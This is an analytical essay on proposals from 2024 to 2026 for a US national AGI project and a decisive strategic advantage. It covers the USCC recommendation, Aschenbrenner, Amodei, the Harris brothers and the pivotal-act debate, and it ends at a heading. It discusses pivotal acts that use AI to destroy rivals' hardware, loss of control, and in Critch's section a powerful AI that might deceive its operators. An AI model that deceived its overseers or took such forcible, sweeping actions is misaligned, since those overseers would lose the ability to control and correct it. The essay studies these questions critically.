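# National AGI projects and the pursuit of decisive strategic advantage

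## The proposals of 2024 and 2025 and the terms needed to judge them

A national AGI project is an effort, run by a government or directed by one through contracts and merged companies, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 and 2025 several American writers and one congressional commission argued that the United States should have such a project, or at least that it and its allies should reach AGI before China does. Some of them also wanted a lead so large that no rival could resist whoever held it. Their reasoning resembles an older proposal about private laboratories, in which a well-meaning developer uses its first powerful AI system for a "pivotal act", a single action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic system.

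Critics reply that a state seeking such a lead endangers other countries and perhaps its own citizens. The dispute is partly moral, about who may rightfully impose such a large decision on everyone else, and partly factual, about how much power an AI lead would give a state and how rivals would respond.

### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. AGI is a lower standard, so a system that could do any desk job about as well as a competent employee would count as AGI but not as a superintelligence.

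People who expect one to follow soon after the other usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In Bostrom's formulation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort applied to improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve further). Optimization power rises slowly while human engineers supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, growth slows and there is no explosion.

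This matters for anyone who talks about a "lead", because a lead measured in months and a lead measured in capability can come apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two projects follow the same path twelve months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is four times as capable as the follower. If AI-driven research cuts the doubling time to one month, and holds it there for a year, the same twelve months amount to a factor of about 4,000. Advocates of a government project tend to assume something like the faster case. (What a factor of 4,000 on some index of capability would be worth in a war is a separate question, and a harder one.)

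Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The "other" advantages matter because a country could own the best AI model and still lack the factories, weapons or secure supply lines it would need to dominate anyone. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a state that leaves its neighbors alone can still hold a decisive advantage.

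Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them has the system without paying to train it, though running it at scale still takes many chips. A single theft can therefore erase a lead that rests on weights alone. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight".

### Three aims that the debate often merges

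A country is ahead if it has better AI systems than its rivals, or has them sooner. It is decisively ahead, or has a decisive strategic advantage, if its rivals could not stop it even by acting together. Coercion means using that advantage to force others to do what the leader wants, such as giving up their own AI programs.

The early nuclear age shows how much these can differ. The United States was clearly ahead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It is much less clear whether its small stockpile would have let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Washington never gave Moscow an ultimatum to abandon its bomb program, so the question was still untested when the monopoly ended.

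The three aims need different defenses. A government can justify being ahead on the ordinary grounds of prosperity and self-defense. A decisive lead gives other states something to fear even if its holder means well, because they can observe its capability but only guess at its intentions. Justifying coercion also requires a claim to some right over the people coerced. Writers too easily treat an argument for one aim as an argument for another. The premise that China must not dominate the world through AI does not imply that the United States must be able to, since a rough balance between the two countries would also keep China from dominating.

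Four proposals set the terms of the debate:

- **June 2024.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He predicted that the US government would draw AGI development into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should.
- **October 2024.** Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in powerful AI.
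- **November 2024.** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a government program to race to AGI.
- **April 2025.** Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of what a national project would need in order to withstand Chinese espionage and sabotage.

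Aschenbrenner explicitly wants the United States to be decisively ahead. He holds that superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States needs a comfortable margin over China, partly so that it can slow down for safety. The Harris brothers see similar stakes and focus mostly on security, reasonably arguing that a project whose model weights leak has little or no lead.

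Amodei explains most plainly what a lead would be for. His coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy, which he calls the carrot. It would continue until even its adversaries found it better to accept the bargain than to hold out. He does not ask for a government AGI project, and companies would go on building the systems. The Commission did ask for a government project, but it discussed only reaching AGI first, not how to use the resulting lead.

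### What the Commission recommended

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American security. It has no executive power, and Congress can ignore its advice. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated November 19, made 32 recommendations and marked ten as especially significant. The first of the ten was for Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

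The first of two proposed actions is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to use it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others, at a pace and scale "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Multiyear authority matters because Congress ordinarily funds the government a year at a time, and a company will hesitate to build a data center if it is promised only one year of funding.

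The most concrete part of the recommendation is that Congress should also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules under which the government can move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Orders rated DO go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. Most military orders placed under the system are rated DO. A DX rating would therefore be a strong measure, because a maker of chips or electrical transformers with a DX order for an AI data center would have to fill it before much conventional defense work.

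The goal itself is much vaguer, because the USCC's definition of AGI contains two different thresholds. The USCC defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is the usual sense of the term. It added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. A program manager could therefore judge the goal met by the first threshold when it was still far off by the second. The glossary of *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper on Chinese open models, still refers readers to this definition.

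The published text also leaves out most of the details that would determine how closely the program resembled the Manhattan Project. Reporting on its release in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong of Reuters noted that the commissioners stressed public-private partnership but offered no specific investment strategies. The recommendation does not specify who would own the model weights, who could order the system's use, or what safety finding would justify a halt. The word "acquiring" could mean building the system in a federal laboratory or buying it from a company.

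Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, gave more detail in an early 2025 interview with Axios. He said the United States had to be the "first mover" and should do this through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had both worked through contracts with industry. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. But the Army owned the plants, controlled the information and took possession of the product. The comparison leaves open how much of that ownership and control, if any, a contract for AGI would give the government.

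Axios also asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks the country would have to confront, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He argued for urgency on the grounds that China's progress was uncertain. Washington, he said, should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further along than anyone had thought. That is a plausible reason to prepare early, but it is not evidence that China was racing to AGI, since a policy of assuming the worst about a rival would be the same whether or not the rival was racing.

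None of this is a stated wish for a decisive strategic advantage, let alone for coercion. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, came closest, but he described something less than domination when he told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

### Whether the Commission repeated the call

USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) makes ten priority recommendations, none of which publicly calls for an AGI program. The commissioners placed one of the ten, on "advanced technology competition" with China, in a classified annex. It could concern AGI, quantum computing, or something else.

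In the open text, the language of a national race had moved to quantum computing. The USCC asked Congress for a "Quantum First" goal by 2030, arguing that the advantage of moving first could have irreversible strategic consequences. The commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" would gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". This claim is stronger than anything in the previous year's AGI recommendation, and in making it the commissioners shift from the idea of being ahead toward that of being decisively ahead without noting the change.

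The 2025 priorities for AI itself concerned denial, meaning limits on foreign access to advanced chips. The commissioners wanted technology to track export-controlled chips, and they wanted advanced chips to be rented to foreign customers instead of sold. These customers would use the most powerful exportable chips only through the cloud, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity.

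The next report came out on November 18, 2026. By then the Commission's chair was Randall Schriver, who had joined Kuiken in the Axios interview, and Kuiken was vice chair. The overview page of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists a chapter on China's bid to control the AI "stack", from silicon wafers to model weights, but none on an American AGI effort. A Chinese-language news summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes the main AI proposals among the 30 recommendations. The commissioners asked for independent security reviews and time-limited authorization before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for designated purposes such as critical infrastructure. They also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI program. The full list of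 recommendations would be stronger evidence, but a reporter would be unlikely to leave out a renewed call for a Manhattan Project.

It seems likely, then, that the Commission made its most famous recommendation only once. Its attention might have moved partly for a reason the staff gave in the working paper on open models. They argued that open models let Chinese manufacturers gather industrial data at scale without the most advanced hardware, so even successful controls on training chips might not stop China from building an advantage. If much of the contest is over using AI across an economy, a program to be first to AGI would address only part of it.

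### What the government has done since

The Genesis Mission is the federal action whose rhetoric most resembles the Commission's proposal. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets in one platform, and to train AI models and agents on it for research in fields such as energy and materials. Its stated purpose is to speed up science. Such a platform might be useful to a later AGI effort, but the order does not call for building AGI.

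The US government has mostly dealt with the frontier companies as a customer and a supervisor. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their technology to military and administrative work. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had said that he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force therefore seems more likely to be an office for overseeing private companies than the AI developer or army its name suggests.

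The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) also examined public ownership, in the form of federal shareholdings. It framed the idea around asset allocation and the distribution of the wealth that AI may produce. A minority shareholder does not usually decide which models a company trains, although a government with a large enough stake could try.

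Export controls are still the main American instrument toward China, and officials disagree about how hard to press them. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, the Commission found in November 2026 that the gap in computing power remained significant, primarily because of American restrictions, but that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in third countries, including Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule that month to block this access, after the Treasury secretary and members of Congress criticized it for doing too little. Two weeks later, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), described American policy as standing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considered a middle path more likely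 than either. These policies are meant to keep the United States ahead, but a government seeking a decisive lead would be unlikely to bargain over chips.

As of early December 2026, no state AGI project is publicly known to exist. Congress has not created the program the Commission asked for. Beijing subsidizes AI heavily, as it does other favored industries, but has not announced an AGI project. One could exist in secret, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would need the few chip suppliers, power grids and well-known researchers that investors and reporters already watch, so complete concealment seems implausible. A gradual change would be easier to miss. Under the definition used here, private companies could become a national project without any founding law if government contracts came to determine what they train, who holds the weights and who may use the result.

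## The case for a government project that wins decisively

Aschenbrenner expects roughly this kind of slide into state control through contracts. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the government need not literally nationalize the AI laboratories. The Defense Department might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. By 2027 or 2028, the few hundred core researchers would be working at a secure site.

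Aschenbrenner's main claim is that a government project is coming whether or not anyone likes it, a claim he calls "not normative, but descriptive." His evidence is mostly historical. In early 2020 many American officials dismissed the coronavirus, and within weeks Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP to fight its effects. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the United States launched a full-scale bomb effort only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course of neglect, alarming demonstrations and then a rush. Because the government eventually acted in both cases, they illustrate what a late response might look like better than they show that one is likely. His forecast runs through 2028, so it could still come true.

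The same chapter also recommends the project, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options. The forecast does not support this recommendation, because a government could take over AGI development and do it badly, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges, and Congress could decline to fund a project that was wise. The one piece of advice he draws from the forecast alone is that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so a couple of years before an intelligence explosion rather than in the middle of one, because it will need time to secure and merge the laboratories. Someone who thinks the project is a mistake could accept that advice only after deciding that opposition was futile.

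The recommendation therefore needs its own argument. Most of it comes from the preceding chapter of *Situational Awareness*, on the contest with China.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, and close to his own wording, the argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence will compress a century of military technological progress into less than a decade.
2. A lead of one to three years could therefore be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.
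3. Such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it.
4. China will make an all-out effort to reach AGI, and can compete by building faster than the United States and stealing what it has not invented.
5. A dictatorship that won could impose its will on other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
6. An early arms control treaty would not hold, because whoever broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.
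7. A lead of about two years would give the democracies time to make superintelligence safe, and a lead of two months would not.

He concludes that the United States and its allies must win by a comfortable margin and then use their position to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He argues that the government should run the project because private companies probably cannot protect their model weights from the full force of Chinese espionage. He considers this security argument nearly sufficient on its own, but he also argues that no chief executive should command such a weapon.

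The claim about research speed rests on the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night. Armies would change as if they had gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft. He does not think a country without superintelligence could make up for it with strength elsewhere, as a country behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can, because its rival would be ahead in everything at once.

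Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a gap with the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders, but the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. Yet after more than five weeks of bombing, the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which had given the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

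He does not spell out the arithmetic connecting this gap to an AI lead. If military research runs ten times as fast as it used to, each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress, so a gap of 20 to 30 years requires a lead of two to three years. A one-year lead would be enough only if research ran 20 to 30 times as fast.

His argument also relies on automated factories to turn the research into deployed weapons. He finds it plausible that economies could grow by tens of percent a year once robots do the physical work. At 30 percent a year, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, the scale at which he imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In two years, however, it grows by only about 70 percent, so the industrial advantage would arrive well after the technical one unless the factories multiply much faster than the economy as a whole.

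Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. He has in mind weapons that need little manufacturing: superhuman hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or new biological weapons. The Gulf War comparison cannot show that so short a lead would be decisive, because at ten times the normal pace three months is worth only two and a half years of military research.

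Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, since they normally let a weaker state refuse a stronger one's demands. He suggests several ways around them. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks some combination would probably work. His standard for success is to obliterate a rival's military power without taking significant casualties, so a few surviving warheads would mean failure.

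Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected that to change once Beijing took AGI seriously. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, which he thought were good enough, and Huawei's AI chip seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest data centers, and China had a clear advantage there because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States had.

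That would leave better algorithms as the main American asset. He thought they might soon be as useful as having a data center ten or even a hundred times larger, but a spy could pass on the essentials in an hour's phone call. Stolen weights would be worse still, because China could use a copied AI researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, and it could finish first if it took fewer precautions.

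Aschenbrenner's case against a Chinese victory rests on uncertainty about values. He writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so prefers institutions that can notice and correct their mistakes. A ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt, which are how societies have usually corrected that sort of mistake. This reasoning applies to anyone who holds such power, including an American president. Aschenbrenner writes that whoever has the power will face a terrible temptation to use it. In this chapter he responds with the hope that Americans will keep to the pluralism of their founders, which is much less than he demands of China.

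He argues more carefully against an early treaty. In the 1980s, he notes, the superpowers agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals but still kept thousands of warheads each. A government that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained very little, so the agreements were stable. If both sides had cut to zero, a small secret arsenal would have let its owner dominate the other. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a secret program that got a few months ahead could win outright. Each side would know the other could do this, and so would have reason to cheat first.

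### Why two years would be safer than two months

Aschenbrenner wants a large lead partly because he takes the danger from AI itself seriously. During an intelligence explosion, developers might see ambiguous signs that their next system would not do what they intended. They might then want to stop for six months, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

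If the leader stops for six months and the rival does not, a two-year lead shrinks to eighteen months, which is still within the range Aschenbrenner considers decisive, but a two-month lead becomes a four-month deficit. A leader in a close race who foresees this will not stop, so both sides continue despite warning signs. This is the strongest part of his argument, because it gives people who fear a loss of control a reason to care who is ahead and by how much.

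However, a country that needs its lead for military superiority can't spend all of it on safety. If superiority takes at least a one-year lead, a country that is two years ahead can spend only twelve months on safety before its superiority is in doubt. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use those months that way. On Aschenbrenner's account, each month of lead is worth most of a year of military research, and a government that sought a lead because it believed this will find it painful to give up six months.

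He also favors a single project because American companies are racing one another. If three laboratories are a month apart, none can pause for six months on its own, even if China is far behind. They would have to coordinate, and he doubts that ordinary regulation could make them do so in time. He expects the situation to change every week and leaders to make hard decisions on poor information, much as they would in a war.

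### The offer after victory

If it becomes clear that the United States will win decisively, Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China and other adversaries a deal rather than conquer them. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a non-proliferation regime, meaning rules, inspections and penalties that keep a dangerous technology from spreading. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know that they cannot win. The offer is also meant to prevent a last-ditch attack on Western projects.

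*The Project* describes a similar bargain for a broader group of countries, including some that are not democracies. The bargain is modeled on Atoms for Peace (Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology), the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its partners would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that joined. In return, those countries would give up any superintelligence projects they had, make safety commitments about the AI they deployed, and accept limits on applications with military uses. American military power would back the arrangement, as Aschenbrenner believes it has backed the nuclear one.

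The AI version differs from the nuclear precedent in an important way, because America's main rival would be among the states that gave up the technology. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five states to keep their weapons, including the Soviet Union, which was then America's main rival and had helped draft the treaty. It is also unclear whether Beijing would wait for such an offer or believe it.

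A smaller group of allies would build the system together. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the result against anyone without each other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would bring industry. Aschenbrenner hopes these partners would check American power. The history gives this only modest support, since Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and by early 1948 the British had given up their right of consent.

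Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and use it to coerce other countries, but only to stop them from building superintelligence or using it dangerously. He would otherwise leave their governments alone. This is a real limit on how the United States would use its advantage, but a later president could abandon that limit and use the same weapons for other purposes.

### The premises that carry the most weight

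The argument depends most on the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive, because that claim supports two separate parts of it. One is that the United States must not come second. The other is that a treaty would fail, since the temptation to cheat is so strong only if a few months' head start settles the contest. If an AI lead gave its holder a large advantage that rivals could survive, as most new weapons have, both parts would be weaker, because coming second would be tolerable and a country would gain less by cheating.

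The plan also depends on rivals tolerating the period when the leader pulls away. Aschenbrenner expects a big incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centers during this period, and he writes that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous". The deal he wants to offer rivals would come only afterward. If a rival attacks before then, the leader may never win the advantage it needs to offer that deal.

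A third condition is that the United States can obtain a two-year lead, and the early evidence was not encouraging. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and R1 matched o1 on many benchmarks. Published models are an imperfect guide, because laboratories keep stronger ones in-house and benchmarks do not measure who has more computing power. Still, the plan requires a China strong enough to justify an emergency project but weak enough to fall two years behind. The United States could have its safety margin without a crash program if China were much weaker, and would be in the tight race that Aschenbrenner most fears if China were only a few months behind.

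### Amodei's coalition

Amodei accepts much of this picture but not the government project. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls his plan for a coalition of democracies an "entente strategy" and presents it as his current guess. The coalition would secure its supply chain, expand its computing power quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. He would settle for a clear but temporary advantage. The coalition would offer its bargain to one country after another during the contest, to isolate its worst adversaries. Aschenbrenner's main offer to China would come later.

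Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies, contain them, and limit their use of AI for repression. Containment is a more modest aim than being able to defeat a nuclear power without significant losses. Much like Aschenbrenner, Amodei would use a lead to build AI more carefully. He argues that denying China chips for a few years would give the democracies enough of a buffer to do this and still finish comfortably first. He would restrain the race among their own companies through a common legal framework rather than a merger.

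Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what holds China back. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese chips would be good enough and that electricity was the main constraint. Amodei calls chips and the tools to make them the single greatest bottleneck, and says China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips. If Amodei is right, export controls can preserve much of the lead even if China steals model weights, because it would still need chips to run them at scale. If Aschenbrenner is right, export controls do little to preserve the lead, which depends instead on keeping secrets and building power plants.

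They also use doubts about nuclear deterrence differently. Amodei is not sure that a deterrent would hold against a state with far better AI, which might locate submarines, mislead the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, and says only that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. Even a modest chance that deterrence fails is a good reason not to fall behind, but a plan that relies on overcoming a rival's deterrent needs a much higher chance of success, since a failed attempt could end in nuclear war.

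Amodei does not think a rough balance between the United States and China would be enough either, because each power could still use AI to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI with which to resist. He therefore wants more change inside autocracies than Aschenbrenner, who would offer Beijing non-interference. In 2024 he hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay on top and their AI helps dissidents in ways that dictators cannot block. In 2026 he gave high priority to helping democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside. He also raised the possibility, without fully endorsing it, that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. The Chinese government would thus have more to fear from the military lead Amodei wants, even though it is smaller than the one Aschenbrenner wants.

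The limits he proposes apply mainly to the democracies themselves. He argues that they should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and wants close oversight of autonomous weapons so that a handful of people cannot command a drone army alone. These rules would protect the coalition's citizens but do little for people elsewhere who might face its military superiority.

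The emphasis on an alliance continued into mid-2026. In May, Anthropic argued in a policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so that they can shape its rules, and that their main task was not to squander a substantial lead in computing power. In June, Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the cooperation it proposed as mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies, closed off from autocracies by supply chains and export controls.

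Critics doubt that the coalition is as restrained as its name suggests. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Private remarks by unnamed people are weak evidence of what Amodei wants. But a military superiority so robust that adversaries would give up competing is close to a decisive strategic advantage, even if he never uses that term.

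### Security first

Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that until someone secures the laboratories "there is no lead for us to lose". Both of the other plans also have to solve this problem. Because Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies may not, an advance in a private laboratory might reach the Chinese military before the American one. Former intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that once an American company got close to superintelligence, China would probably copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the company's remaining work, and finish the job itself.

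The brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of whom they do not name, and redacted some of the most sensitive passages, so readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. The public record of Chinese theft from American technology companies makes the general claim plausible, but it does not show that every laboratory's weights have already been stolen.

They argue that securing the weights against theft would not be enough. Suppose a project keeps its weights in a perfectly secure data center and an adversary destroys the building. The project must then either fall behind or move to a less secure site, where the adversary can steal the weights. In a race, preventing theft therefore also requires preventing sabotage. They say some attacks costing about $20,000 could disable multibillion-dollar infrastructure for six months. They add, crediting the AI safety researcher Dan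 Hendrycks, that the problem eases if neither side is racing, because a country can then store its weights safely and wait.

They propose to delay China's progress, secure American research and, only once that security is in place, advance toward a superintelligence that people can control. They want the project to pursue the delay by working with offensive intelligence operations from its first day, because the operatives they interviewed insisted that no one knows whether a capability is real until they use it against an adversary. They admit that this could escalate, possibly to war, but consider mutual sabotage more likely and argue that building superintelligence would provoke attacks anyway. That may be true, but a rival can more easily tolerate a competitor's research than attacks on its own.

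The brothers want the United States to have the capability to dominate, and write that the right project could give it a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage". They do not rule out diplomacy, but would wait for hardware that could verify an agreement without trust, such as chips that report on their own use and resist tampering. They say much less than Aschenbrenner about what the winner should demand, and attach more conditions to winning at all. Researchers privately gave them estimates, typically between 10 and 80 percent, of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. They therefore want a project that can halt if its security or control measures fail, and that builds narrower tools until its leaders are confident they can control a general system.

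The brothers also want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly so that Washington could choose not to build superintelligence at all. Aschenbrenner's plan allows for a pause but not for this choice. Forgoing superintelligence is the most cautious option in their study, but it would be safe only if China could not build it alone. Since the brothers see no trustworthy agreement available yet, the option may depend on the campaign to delay China, which is the most aggressive part of the study.

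## How the state project compares with a laboratory's pivotal act

A sabotage campaign to delay China, like the one the Harris brothers propose, would be a state version of the pivotal act, which AI safety writers first imagined a private laboratory carrying out. The best-known argument for a pivotal act is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

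### Why one careless builder is enough

Yudkowsky argues that weaker and weaker developers become able to build a dangerous system, because GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader's own caution would not stop the other five from doing so.

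In his view, this rules out two easier plans. If all the leading developers agreed to hold back, someone else would still catch up eventually, unless progress in chips and software also stopped worldwide. If the leader built only a weak, harmless AI, a competitor would build a stronger one months later. In 2022, his usual example of such a competitor was Facebook's AI research group. He concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, someone must use it to do something large enough to stop the rest.

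His standard example is to "burn all GPUs" with microscopic machines designed by an AI. He says that he does not advocate this, and that it only mildly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need. He expects mainstream politics to continue to refuse to discuss any act that would work, so he chose an example he could honestly disown. As a result, readers cannot assess the acts he might actually favor.

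Yudkowsky also argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop other developers, who do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. The act therefore needs an AI that could kill everyone, and its builders must make it safe on the first serious try. He writes that he would accept an AGI that could carry out the act if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%. That gamble makes sense only to someone who, like him, thinks extinction is otherwise nearly certain.

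Aschenbrenner's case for a national project depends heavily on which country wins, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it makes little difference whether an American or a Chinese laboratory builds the AI that escapes control.

### Critch's objection to the intention

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued against pivotal acts in two posts in 2022. In the first, he claimed that a laboratory does harm merely by planning one, long before it has the means. He meant forcible acts, which violate or threaten to violate other people's property or the norms of public communication. For example, a laboratory might hack its competitors and destroy their data, release tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, or flood the media with AI-written campaigns to get competitors legally shut down.

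Such a laboratory would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighboring institutions, which would then stop cooperating with the laboratory or supporting it. Employees would also trust one another less as the staff grew, because they would know one another less well and a new employee who doubted the plan would look like a possible traitor. If the team got its powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves, and people under that pressure act rashly.

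Rivals would learn of the plan, for example from departing employees. They would want to finish first, partly to keep some control over the future and partly to try their own ideas about safety. They would also fear being injured if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch expects both motives to make them hurry and take more risks.

He then takes apart the argument he had heard from dozens of people, which runs as follows:

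1. AGI could cause human extinction.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause extinction.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, but in the second he would replace what the group allows with what "the world allows". The conclusion then no longer follows, because the world includes governments, which can stop a project without using a laboratory's AI. Critch thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the laboratory must do everything itself. Well before AGI, a laboratory will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people, and it can show these to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology.

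Critch does support developing ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds AGI unsafely. He objects to AI developers making those plans. An invasive operation is already dangerous, and handing it to a new AI that might be deceiving its operators would make it more so.

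Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it, they would reach the same outcome through what he calls a pivotal process. Critch prefers the process, though he does not predict that it would succeed. He considers it safer because it changes the world a piece at a time. He also considers it easier, because it would not keep alarming people with news that one group plans to remake the world, and because no laboratory would have to recruit people who think like villains. A chief executive might worry that employees willing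 to break into other companies for the greater good would one day steal the AI and use it against him.

### The replies

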